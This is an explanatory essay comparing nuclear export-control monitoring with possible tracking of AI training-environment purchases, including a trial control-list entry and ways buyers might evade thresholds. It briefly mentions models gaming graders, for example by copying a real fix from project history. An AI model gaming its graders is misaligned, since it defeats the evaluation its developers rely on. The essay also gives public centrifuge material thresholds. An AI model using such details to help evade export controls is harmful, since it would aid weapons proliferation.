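# Nuclear Procurement Monitoring as a Model for Tracking AI Training Data

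## Nuclear procurement monitoring and the training data AI developers buy

Nuclear procurement monitoring means looking for a hidden nuclear weapons programme through what it buys or tries to buy. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear activities under agreements with states, both do this, and exporting companies help. *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009) explains that the agency's efforts rest on the premise that people developing an undeclared programme have to buy sensitive items on the open market, leaving traces that "may reveal early indicators of proliferation". Matti Tarvainen headed the IAEA unit that analyses nuclear trade at the time.

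The premise has not always held. Some states had been following signs of Libya's covert weapons programme for a while before it came to light in December 2003. The IAEA had also picked up weak indications, Tarvainen wrote, but was unsure whether they mattered. A procurement network spanning many countries supplied the programme, and the agency had no verification tools designed for such networks.

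AI developers have also become heavy buyers. They buy practice tasks and simulated workplaces from outside suppliers to train agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step work on a computer with little supervision. If a future rule banned a certain kind of agent, a developer secretly building one might still have to buy the training material, and those purchases might reveal the project. It is not yet clear whether they would, and finding out takes some knowledge of both nuclear procurement and the market for AI training data.

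### Why centrifuge programmes bought abroad

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons designers want around 90 per cent. The same machines can make both, and a plant that has enriched uranium to reactor grade has already done about two-thirds of the separation work needed for weapons-grade material. A civilian enrichment plant can therefore make other governments nervous.

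A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes with a rotor, a thin-walled cylinder that spins in a vacuum at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute. Operators feed in uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas at a modest temperature. The spin pushes the heavier molecules a little harder towards the wall, so the gas near the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas on to the next.

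Only a few materials survive those speeds, including high-strength aluminium, maraging steel (a very strong nickel steel), and carbon fibre. The machines also need special bearings, vacuum pumps, and frequency converters that hold the motors at an exact speed. When Pakistan in the 1970s and Iraq in the 1980s set out to build centrifuges, a small number of industrial countries made most of this equipment. Both states turned to suppliers in Europe because buying was much quicker than building a precision-engineering industry at home.

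The centrifuge also made satellites and power meters much less useful for detecting uranium enrichment, and made tracking purchases somewhat more useful. The older method, gaseous diffusion, needed enormous buildings and as much electricity as a city. A centrifuge plant does the same work with a few per cent of the power and fits inside an ordinary-looking industrial hall.

IAEA inspections, which the agency calls safeguards, start instead from a state's declaration of its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors check the declaration by auditing records, measuring material, and installing cameras and numbered seals where material is kept. Tarvainen describes two aims, correctness (what the state declares is true) and completeness (the declaration leaves nothing out). Completeness is much harder to check, and the additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that states began to sign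 in the late 1990s, is meant to help inspectors check it. Under the protocol a state also reports its manufacture of sensitive equipment, its exports of specialised equipment and material and, on request, its imports. But a government may not know everything that happens in its territory, especially in free-trade zones with minimal controls, and a government with a secret programme will not declare it.

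States control the trade. An export licence is a government's permission for a firm to sell a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. The firm tells the licensing office what the item is, who will use it (the end user) and for what (the end use), and officials grant or refuse the licence. Many of the goods are dual-use, meaning they have both ordinary and weapons uses. A frequency converter that could drive a centrifuge can also run textile machinery, so the decision depends as much on the buyer's stated purpose as on the hardware. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of supplier states, keeps common lists of what to control. Refused licences and enquiries that companies turned down are also evidence, because they show what a buyer tried to get.

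### Environments, tasks and graders

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, usually many times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. The training process then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring approaches more likely. Barber and Denain, who wrote up interviews with 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026, define the environment as the simulated workspace. It includes the actions open to the model, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the surroundings that respond to them. They define a task as an instruction and a grader, the test or rubric that scores the result. People in the industry use these terms loosely, and vendors often sell environments and tasks together.

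One example task is fixing a bug in a code repository, which holds a software project's files and their history. The model receives a version of the project in which some automatic tests fail and has to repair the fault. The environment supplies an operating system, the files and the tools to edit and run them. The grader reruns the tests and gives credit if they pass. The builder first has to block ways of cheating, such as looking ahead in the project's history and copying the real fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to this sort of gaming as the most important mark of quality.

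Developers can make tasks of this kind in bulk from public material. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench's makers built their open collection of Python tasks. They began with some 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects on GitHub, the main public host for software, and kept those that clearly described the problem and changed the project's tests. A language model wrote the installation steps for each. An automated check then kept only the tasks where at least one test failed before the human programmer's fix, every failing test passed after it, and the tests that had passed before still passed. That left 21,336 tasks, under 5 per cent of the original changes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Developers who gather tasks this way do not need a vendor, so there is no purchase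 for monitors to find.

Office tasks are harder to find for free. A vendor might build an imitation of a spreadsheet program, load it with raw sales data, and ask for a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference answer. One such environment can hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one. Builders also connect imitations, so that a model working in a code editor gets a message partway through, in a copy of the chat program Slack, asking for something extra. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Plato, a San Francisco vendor that pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations, in fields including customer support, finance, HR and healthcare administration. Plato grades how the agent does the task as well as the result, including whether it followed the rules.

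A task is useful for training only while the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails it, because identical scores contain nothing to learn from. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent at the start, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. Environments last longer. Kourabi and Patel call copied websites a one-time purchase that labs reuse for later models. So a developer that has bought a spreadsheet clone will return to buy new and harder tasks to run in it. These repeat orders give a monitor, whether a state agency, an international body or an independent group, more chances to notice the buyer.

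### Who builds them and what they cost

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 young companies selling environments at the start of 2026. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older and much larger firms, such as Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing, grew by supplying human-labelled data and now sell environments too. They can staff a large job, such as a thousand tasks in tax law, faster than a lab could hire the people itself. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher 2026) cites an industry count in which four US companies hold more than 75 per cent of the market. A monitor would face a few big sellers and many tiny ones that come and go. Deeptune, for example, which makes simulated workplaces, raised $43 million in March 2026 and agreed four months later to sell itself to Mercor.

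Vendors do not build all the training tasks. Software companies know their own products best, and Barber and Denain point to partnerships such as the one between Anthropic and Benchling, a maker of biology software, where the partner probably helps create tasks. AI developers also have their own teams build tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" lately, and the reasons they list include saving the vendor's margin and keeping training priorities confidential. Confidentiality would be an especially strong reason for a developer that wanted to hide what it was training.

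Labs buy environments in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment vendors, often as the first customer, on exclusive contracts. They think OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more overall, and is building an in-house team to depend less on suppliers. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams do the ordering, and the parent company already owns the documents, spreadsheets and maps that others have to imitate. Monitoring vendors would therefore reveal much of Anthropic's programme but perhaps little of Google's. Kourabi and Patel also believe that labs are acquiring defunct startups to make environments from their private code, and records would show these purchases as company acquisitions.

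Prices vary with the field and the quality. These are the figures from early 2026:

| Item | Reported price | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One task | $200 to $2,000; $20,000 is possible but rare, for complex software engineering | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
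| Vendor contract | Often six to seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive deal | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |

Some of these sums are small enough to overlook. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, according to Kourabi and Patel, and at the going rate of $20,000 each, 500 of them would come to $10 million. But Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year, and $1 billion would buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each, the top of the ordinary range. They compare this with the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. Because computing dominates the budget, a monitor that looked only at the size of payments would notice chip purchases long before task purchases.

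The newer figures, from October 2026, are more about companies than single items. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, has passed the middle of the eight-figure range in annualised revenue with nine staff. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said that four of the top five closed-source US labs are paying customers. If revenue is around $50 million and those four account for nearly all of it, each pays something like $3 million a quarter, which fits the contract sizes from the start of the year. Wu also estimates that the complexity of the company's environments has to double every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models. Scale AI, another large data company, wrote in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments. Stanciuc notes that the training firm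 micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data to build environments from.

### The rule a monitor would be checking

Suppose a rule allowed AI developers to build only tools, not autonomous general agents. A tool here does a limited kind of job at a person's direction, such as drafting tax returns for an accountant to check. An autonomous general agent takes on open-ended work in many fields and chooses its own steps. If a monitor could see the training tasks, environments and expert labour a developer bought or tried to buy, could the monitor tell that the developer was secretly building such an agent?

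Monitoring purchases can expose a developer only if it depends on outside suppliers and its orders look different from those of a law-abiding toolmaker. Both conditions are doubtful, because developers can get tens of thousands of tasks from public code without buying anything, and a law-abiding toolmaker might also buy a spreadsheet clone to train a spreadsheet tool. A buyer might stand out by ordering practice in fields as varied as accounting, chip design and hospital administration, or by ordering tasks that take days, which an agent needs if it is to work alone for that long. Sellers may not be much help in telling buyers apart. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how far customers used the environments for RL and how far to generate worked examples. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90 per cent knows roughly what it is for, but there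 is no agreed measure of how autonomous or general a model is.

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have a tools-only rule in force, and no public body is known to monitor purchases of agent-training material, though intelligence services may well do so and would not disclose it. Existing rules mostly concern chips. The newest came on 16 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries must now identify their end users. This know-your-customer duty applies to computing, but it has some bearing on data because it covers a service with no shipment.

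Almost no rules of this sort apply to training data itself. Dagher writes that "virtually no laws" govern how US data vendors deal with Chinese AI companies, some of which are their customers. A Justice Department programme bars bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but it excludes data that does not relate to an individual, which is much of what vendors sell to AI labs. In July 2026, China was consulting its own companies about export controls that could cover training data, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). All of these measures, including those still under discussion, concern who may receive something, while a tools-only rule would concern what the recipient makes with it.

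### What published verification proposals watch

Nearly all research on how states could check compliance with an AI agreement begins with hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods. A state could use five of them without the suspect's permission: satellite and infrared imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data analysis, and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two rely on chips that report their location or any forbidden use.

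Financial intelligence comes closest to procurement monitoring. Under this proposal, banks would flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware, and analysts would compare the payments with customs records. Wasil and colleagues name shell companies as a weakness, a problem also familiar from nuclear smuggling. Banks could in principle also flag payments to environment vendors. Wasil and colleagues do not propose this, and a monitor would need a list of vendors and some idea of what an unusual order looks like.

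Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss how to locate computing power, confirm that known data centres are not running a large training job, and authenticate tests of a model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six layers of verification. One is on the chip, two use devices attached near it, and three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Their scope includes rules about training data, but the checking takes place at the data centre, by establishing which data went into a declared training run. A purchase record would be available earlier, possibly by months, and would not require access to the buyer's machines.

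Other lists cover more than computing but leave out data purchases. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes mandatory reports on what models can do, outside evaluations, resident auditors, espionage and whistleblowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines monitoring of chips with a ban on some research. Its inspection body would rely mainly on member states for key intelligence, much as the IAEA does for trade data.

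*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) has the fullest catalogue of verification mechanisms, with 28, a few of which concern training data. Inspectors could log and review the data used for training on monitored chips, looking for forbidden improvements, though Scher concedes that such improvements would be hard to define and that methods for proving which data trained a model need more research. An agreement could also cap the share of computer code in training data, at 5 per cent for instance, to keep models from becoming able to automate the forbidden research. Inspectors would check the cap by identifying the data and sorting it into code and everything else. Separately, developers could secure their high-quality RL environments to keep them from spreading. None of these mechanisms involves monitoring data sales. The financial intelligence Scher discusses targets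 chip rentals and hiring, and the sting operations, a technique police have used against weapons procurement, target researchers, chip owners and similar early threats. Scher observes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, which is probably part of the reason.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including several of these, policy by policy. Two use financial intelligence and two look for illegal chip trade. The comparison lists no monitoring of data purchases for any of them, but it covers only agreements that work through hardware, so it was unlikely to include such monitoring.

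Their main finding is still a reason to look at purchases. They argue that measures tracking new chips from the factory hold up fairly well, but that finding hidden facilities becomes intractable as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Uranium enrichment plants also became harder to detect when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion. The operators of a small hidden data centre would still need tasks and graders to train an agent, and they would have to buy any they could not make themselves or collect from public code.

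## Writing the list of items to watch

Monitors cannot examine every sale, so they begin with a list of goods to watch. The nuclear lists date back to May 1974, when India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports, and these meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). On 11 January 1978, according to the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines*, eight countries sent the agency similar letters about nuclear exports. The agency published the suppliers' guidelines as Information Circular 254 (INFCIRC/254).

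The guidelines came with a trigger list, named because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. The group then did very little for 13 years, according to its own account, revised for the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). In 1992 its members added a second list, of dual-use industrial goods, after Iraq bought unlisted equipment and used it to make items on the trigger list. The dual-use list had about 65 entries and took effect on 1 January 1993, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The group now has 48 member governments.

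### What an exporter has to do

A finished centrifuge rotor is on the trigger list because it is designed especially for enrichment. The exporter's government may approve a sale only after the receiving government gives formal assurances. If the receiving state has no nuclear weapons, it must also have accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, not only on the plant that will use the rotor. (The group made an exception for India's civilian programme in 2008.) The receiving state must also promise not to transfer enrichment equipment to another country without the exporting government's consent.

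Steel exported for rotors falls under the dual-use list, where the conditions mostly concern the buyer. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), the exporter's government should first obtain a statement from the end user of what the steel is for and where it will go. It should also obtain an assurance that neither the steel nor any replica will end up in nuclear explosives or in a fuel-cycle plant outside IAEA safeguards. Officials consider whether the goods suit the stated use, whether that use suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has a history of clandestine purchases. Members tell each other which dual-use sales they refuse, and before approving a sale that another member has refused, a government should consult that member. The guidelines are not binding under international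 law, and each government writes them into its own legislation and decides its own licences.

The two lists also differ in precision. The trigger list gives examples of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work, so an exporter has to know why the equipment was designed. The dual-use list is definitive and was meant to include only items that are both "significant" and "controllable". An exporter compares the product with a set of numbers. A list for AI training material would have to be of the dual-use type, because a vendor that copies a spreadsheet program makes the same copy for a toolmaker as for a developer of a forbidden agent.

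### Three entries taken apart

The thresholds below come from the July 2023 text. The IAEA published a newer consolidated version in April 2026. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) describes only one 2025 change, involving turboexpanders, which chill gas in heavy-water production.

Item 2.C.11 covers maraging steel capable of an ultimate tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals (MPa) or more at 20 °C, which means that breaking it takes a pull of at least about 20 tonnes per square centimetre of cross-section. Strength matters because spinning puts the wall of a tube under stress. In a thin-walled cylinder this stress is ρv², where ρ is the density of the material and v is the speed of the wall, so the wall fails when v reaches √(σ/ρ), where σ is the tensile strength. Steel at the threshold, with a density of about 8,000 kilograms per cubic metre, could in theory reach 494 metres per second, while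 ordinary structural steel of 400 MPa would burst at about 225. Enrichment rises steeply with wall speed, so the stronger steel is much more useful to a centrifuge builder. Aluminium is much lighter, so it can reach about 405 metres per second with a strength of only 460 MPa, which is the list's threshold for aluminium tubes.

Steelmakers sell maraging steel in numbered grades. Grade 250 breaks at roughly 1,800 MPa and falls outside the entry, while grade 300 breaks at roughly 2,000 MPa and falls inside it, so a salesperson can usually tell from the order form whether the entry applies. Mills ship this steel soft so that machinists can shape it, and the buyer hardens it later in a furnace. The words "capable of" make the entry cover the steel both before and after hardening, so a buyer can't avoid a licence by ordering it soft. The entry leaves out pieces measuring 75 millimetres or less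 in every direction, which are too small for a typical rotor. The entries for composite tubes and rotor bellows also start at a diameter of 75 millimetres.

Frequency changers, item 3.A.1, supply the current that drives centrifuge motors. The entry covers those with multiphase output of 40 volt-amperes or more, operation at 600 hertz or more, and frequency control better than 0.2 per cent. Mains electricity runs at 50 or 60 hertz. A simple two-pole motor fed at 600 hertz turns at up to 36,000 revolutions a minute, which few factory machines need, although some high-speed cutting tools do. Sellers market frequency changers under many names, including variable speed drives, generators and electronic test equipment, and the notes to the entry list these names so that a clerk does not miss one. A drive inside a larger machine is covered only if it would still meet all three requirements once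 removed.

Pressure transducers, item 3.A.7, convert pressure into an electrical signal. Centrifuge operators need accurate readings of uranium hexafluoride at low pressure, and the gas corrodes many materials. The entry therefore covers transducers that measure absolute pressure and have sensing elements made of, or protected by, resistant materials such as aluminium, nickel or fully fluorinated plastics, with any seals that touch the gas made of the same materials. A transducer with a full scale below 13 kilopascals, about an eighth of atmospheric pressure, is covered if its accuracy is better than 1 per cent of full scale. One with a larger scale is covered if it is accurate to better than 130 pascals when measuring at 13 kilopascals. Since 130 pascals is 1 per cent of 13 kilopascals, a buyer cannot avoid the entry by ordering a transducer with a wider range that is just as accurate at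 low pressure.

This last entry works less well than the other two. Chip factories also handle corrosive gases at low pressure and buy large numbers of the same gauges, so most buyers above the threshold are innocent. The seller can easily tell whether a gauge is on the list, but the licensing decision depends almost entirely on who the buyer is. *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) includes a photograph of transducers from the US company MKS inside Iran's centrifuge plant.

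A good entry uses a measurable property, sets the threshold at a level few innocent buyers need, and lets a company or customs officer apply the test from a data sheet. Where innocent buyers remain, entries often exempt their goods explicitly. The beryllium entry excludes X-ray windows and emeralds (a beryllium mineral), and the entry for large superconducting magnets excludes those for hospital scanners.

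### Slow amendments and quick buyers

Changing an entry requires consensus among all 48 governments in the group, including the United States, Russia and China. A fundamental review of both lists from 2010 to 2013 produced 54 amendments, after which the group set up a standing body of technical experts. The group now posts agreed changes on its website every year and sends them to the IAEA for publication every three years. Each government chooses which version to follow, and national law can lag much further behind. In August 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control office, issued a rule that put into effect some changes the group had agreed in 2005. The European Union was quicker. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) cites the group's July 2024 list as the basis for changes made in November 2025.

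One gap in the lists lasted a decade because the Nuclear Suppliers Group updated two related entries at different times. During its 2010–2013 review, the group raised the maximum diameter of the centrifuges on its trigger list from 400 to 650 millimetres. It did not make the same change to the dual-use entry for composite tubes, which can serve as rotors, until 2023, according to its *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023). In between, a carbon-fibre tube 500 millimetres across was the right size for a listed centrifuge but too wide for the tube entry. Britain announced its own update, including the tube entry, in March 2025 in the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025). Some amendments are very small. In 2019 the group replaced an outdated unit of mass in the entry on mass spectrometers because the old wording might have left a legal loophole, according to the IAEA's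 *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019).

Buyers adapt faster than the list is revised, for example by ordering just below the threshold. Some manufacturers use software to cap their standard frequency drives at slightly under 600 hertz so that they can sell them without a licence. This is legal, but a buyer who can remove the cap has a listed device. The Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore also controls software and encryption keys specially designed to unlock the higher performance.

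Buyers can also respond by ordering the parts. Around 1980, Pakistan's buyers collected the components of frequency inverters in Canada instead of ordering finished units. Under the group's general notes, governments should not let purchases of parts defeat the controls. An unlisted machine needs a licence if a listed component is its "principal element", judged by quantity, value and know-how, and could feasibly be removed. There is no such test for loose parts. In both the 2019 and 2023 texts, governments promise to keep looking for "a workable definition for component parts".

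### Listing software by what it does

A control list can specify steel by its strength, but there is no comparable number for a program, so the closest precedent for listing AI training material is an attempt to control hacking tools. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, to list "intrusion software". Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts that human rights groups had sued a French company over equipment supplied to Libya's government, and that British campaigners wanted to stop repressive governments from buying tools to read people's email and watch their webcams. The intended targets included the spyware sellers FinFisher and HackingTeam.

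The control defined intrusion software by its function. The software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that outside instructions could run. The definition excluded debuggers and reverse-engineering tools. The control applied to systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. Slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement explain that the software itself was left off the list because every instance is different, and because anyone who carried an infected laptop abroad might otherwise be breaking the law.

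Security researchers objected because they do much the same things as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes code that exploits it, to prove that it is real, and then sends the details to a software company in another country. That could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. When the US government proposed a rule to adopt the control in May 2015, it received "a deluge of public comments", according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, and many warned that the rule would discourage defensive research. Officials who had helped draft the control told the campaign group Privacy International that they had never meant it to cover legitimate research tools (*Export controls and the implications for security research tools*), but exporters have to follow the text.

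The members then revised the text. Critics in Just Security credited the good intentions behind one round of changes but still found no clear line between what needed regulating and what did not. In December 2017 the members agreed on wording meant to keep the control from hindering people who report vulnerabilities or take down botnets (networks of hijacked computers), according to *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (Grooten, 2017). The United States did not bring its own version into force until 2022. The exemptions help researchers, but they depend on why somebody is sending the code, which a customs officer cannot test the way they can test a piece of steel.

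### A trial entry for training environments

Suppose a monitor enforcing a tools-only rule wanted a list entry for tasks and environments. Consider three purchases, at prices in line with those Barber and Denain reported. The first, for $450,000, is a copy of a spreadsheet program with 300 tasks that would each take an office worker half an hour. The second, for $4 million, is 20,000 bug-fixing tasks built from public code repositories, at about an hour each. The third, for $2 million, is 100 AI-research tasks, such as making a small model more accurate with a fixed amount of computing. Each would take an expert three days.

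The monitor would have little interest in the spreadsheet copy and would most want to see the research tasks, because they train a model to work alone for days. The bug-fixing set is hard to classify, because developers use such sets to train both coding assistants and autonomous coding agents. The table compares five properties that might define the entry.

| Property and threshold | Spreadsheet copy | Bug-fixing set | AI-research tasks | Innocent buyers above the threshold |
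| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median task takes a skilled person 8 hours or more | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Groups that test models for danger |
| Model can use three or more programs | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Nearly every maker of coding assistants |
| Subject is AI research | Not covered | A few tasks covered | Covered | Universities and testing groups |
| 10,000 tasks or more | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Makers of coding assistants |
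| $10,000 or more per task | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Buyers of complex software-engineering tasks |

The number of tasks is the easiest criterion to check and the least useful. A threshold based on it would flag the bug-fixing set, which a developer could have gathered for free, and miss the research tasks, which come in small numbers because each takes so much work to build. Buyers can also stay under the threshold by splitting an order between vendors.

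Price per task is a better criterion, but the buyer and vendor set it. A vendor could stay under the threshold by charging $1,000 a task and billing the rest as consulting. The usual premium for exclusivity could also push an honest vendor's $2,500 accounting task over the threshold.

The range of tools seems close to what a tools-only rule is about, since an agent that can use many programs can do many jobs. But tools are hard to count. Coding tasks usually come with a command line, from which a model can start any program on the machine, so a set that lists one tool can give the model access to many. A buyer could also stay under the threshold by ordering single-program environments and connecting them in-house, much as Pakistan's buyers assembled inverters.

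Subject area separates the three purchases fairly well, and it is the property a salesperson could judge most quickly. But public repositories include the code of machine-learning libraries, so some of the 20,000 bug fixes would count as AI research. The group's "principal element" test would help, because a few hundred such fixes do not make up the main value of the set. However, subject area would miss a general agent trained on law, accounting and hospital administration, which is the sort of agent the rule forbids.

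Task length is the best of the five because it comes closest to measuring autonomy. It is harder to measure than tensile strength, since people work at different speeds and the vendor would have to time several of them. Vendors that pay professionals by the hour to check tasks probably already have the timesheets.

The following entry is the author's illustration, in the style of the dual-use list. No government or vendor uses it.

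> This entry covers sets of tasks for training AI models by reinforcement learning that have all three of these characteristics: a median completion time of 8 hours or more for people skilled in the work, counted from the earliest starting point that the environment allows; a grader that scores attempts without a person's involvement; and an environment in which the model can run programs of its own choosing. It also covers software, keys or settings that join shorter tasks together, or lift a time limit, so that the result has all three characteristics. It does not cover tasks that anyone can obtain without restriction, or sets of 50 tasks or fewer that the buyer declares are only for testing models.

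The phrase about the earliest starting point serves the same purpose as "capable of" in the steel entry. Without it, a vendor could ship a three-day task with six saved starting points and describe it as six half-day tasks. Note 1 is based on the control on keys that unlock frequency drives. Note 2 follows the nuclear guidelines, which exempt public-domain software because a licence cannot stop anyone from downloading it.

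Under this entry, the research tasks need a licence, but the spreadsheet copy and the bug-fixing set do not. Note 3, the exemption for testing, is the entry's weakest part. The same file can train a model or test one, so the exemption depends on what the buyer intends, like the exemptions for security researchers. A dishonest buyer could order the 100 research tasks through two companies, each declaring that its 50 are for testing. But without the exemption, a laboratory would need a licence for every set it used to test whether a model could do dangerous research.

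The threshold would also go out of date quickly, because training tasks have to grow harder as models improve, whereas physics fixes the strength that a fast rotor needs. Halluminate's chief executive estimated that the complexity of its environments doubles every six to eight months. If completion times grew at that pace, the half-hour spreadsheet tasks would become eight-hour tasks in 24 to 32 months, less than one three-year publication cycle of the nuclear lists. By then every maker of a spreadsheet tool would need a licence, so the monitor would need the power to reset the threshold every few months without a vote of all the governments concerned.

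The trial entry also misses breadth. A developer could train a general agent on four-hour tasks from dozens of fields without ordering anything that met characteristic a. In principle, a monitor could measure breadth by counting how many of the 23 major groups in the US government's standard job classification a buyer's orders covered in a year. But breadth is a property of all of a buyer's orders together, and a single vendor sees only its own sales. Nuclear monitors have a separate tool for this, the government watch list, which Albright and colleagues recommend because it can reveal a suspicious combination of goods that a country is seeking. The combination shows up only if somebody collects the orders in one place.

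## Catching purchases the list leaves out

A buyer can get around a control list by choosing equipment that nobody thought to include. In the 1980s Iraq did this for its main method of enriching uranium. For a second method, the centrifuge, it needed goods that Western governments controlled, and it obtained many of them by lying about their purpose and buying shares in companies that could supply them. Outsiders learned how much Iraq had bought only when UN inspectors arrived after the 1991 Gulf War. The discovery helped to spread catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item or service when the seller knows or suspects that it is for a forbidden end use, or when the government has told the seller so.

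### An enrichment method nobody was watching

Iraq turned to uranium enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Davis and Kay (1992), who had both served on the inspection teams, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the weapons programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

The programme gave priority to electromagnetic isotope separation, or EMIS. An EMIS machine turns uranium into ions (electrically charged atoms), accelerates them with a high voltage and sends the beam through a magnetic field that bends its path. For a given voltage and field, the radius of the curve is proportional to the square root of the ion's mass, so the radius for uranium-238 is about 0.6 per cent larger than for uranium-235. After a half-circle with a radius of 1.2 metres, the two isotopes land about 15 millimetres apart, in separate graphite collectors. The United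 States used such machines, called calutrons, to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then dropped them because they needed so much labour and electricity.

Davis and Kay write that any research laboratory could buy the materials, machine tools, vacuum components and electronics for Iraq's electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) programme without a licence. Iraq still tried to keep its suppliers from guessing what the parts were for, according to *EMIS Procurement*, a case study on exportcontrols.info by the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group. Tarmiya, the first production site, needed about 10,000 tonnes of soft iron for its magnets. Six European companies sold the programme more than 5,600 tonnes, and Iraqi factories did the final machining, which would have revealed what the iron was for. One foundry had an order for six pieces from an Iraqi electrical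 company and, at about the same time, an order for 28 from another European company, six of them identical to the Iraqi order.

Tarmiya also needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies. The Iraqis worried that a large order would alarm a supplier's government, so they bought about 40 in small lots from seven companies and copied some of them. One seller, Universal Voltronics in the United States, agreed in December 1988 to supply six for about $1 million. The official end-use letter gave radio-frequency heating and high-voltage testing as the purpose. That fitted the general specifications, and the company accepted it, although five of the six had the voltage stability that EMIS requires. The Iraqis worried more about buying some 800 tonnes of hollow copper conductor from the Finnish firm Outokumpu, because the product was so specialised. Outokumpu does not appear to have voiced any suspicion.

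Davis and Kay estimate that Tarmiya could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year at full design output, enough for one or two bombs. The estimate on exportcontrols.info is lower, at 10 to 15 kilograms. When the war began, eight of the 70 planned separators were running, and the site had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to roughly 4 per cent.

Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities should have raised questions, but they call overlooking EMIS "a major prewar intelligence error" and blame independent experts as well as the IAEA and national agencies. Gsponer (2001) disputes that everybody missed it. He writes in *Iraq's calutrons* that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen the method, two years before most accounts date the decision. But the companies selling iron, copper and power supplies each saw a small part of the programme, and an analyst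 who added up their sales would still have needed to think of calutrons.

Export controls probably influenced Iraq's choice of calutrons. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Iraqi scientists had preferred them to the hard work of evading controls on more exotic technology. The scientists also told inspectors that they gave up on gaseous diffusion partly because the purchases would have drawn attention. An AI developer hiding a forbidden agent could similarly favour training methods that need few outside purchases.

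### Buying into the suppliers

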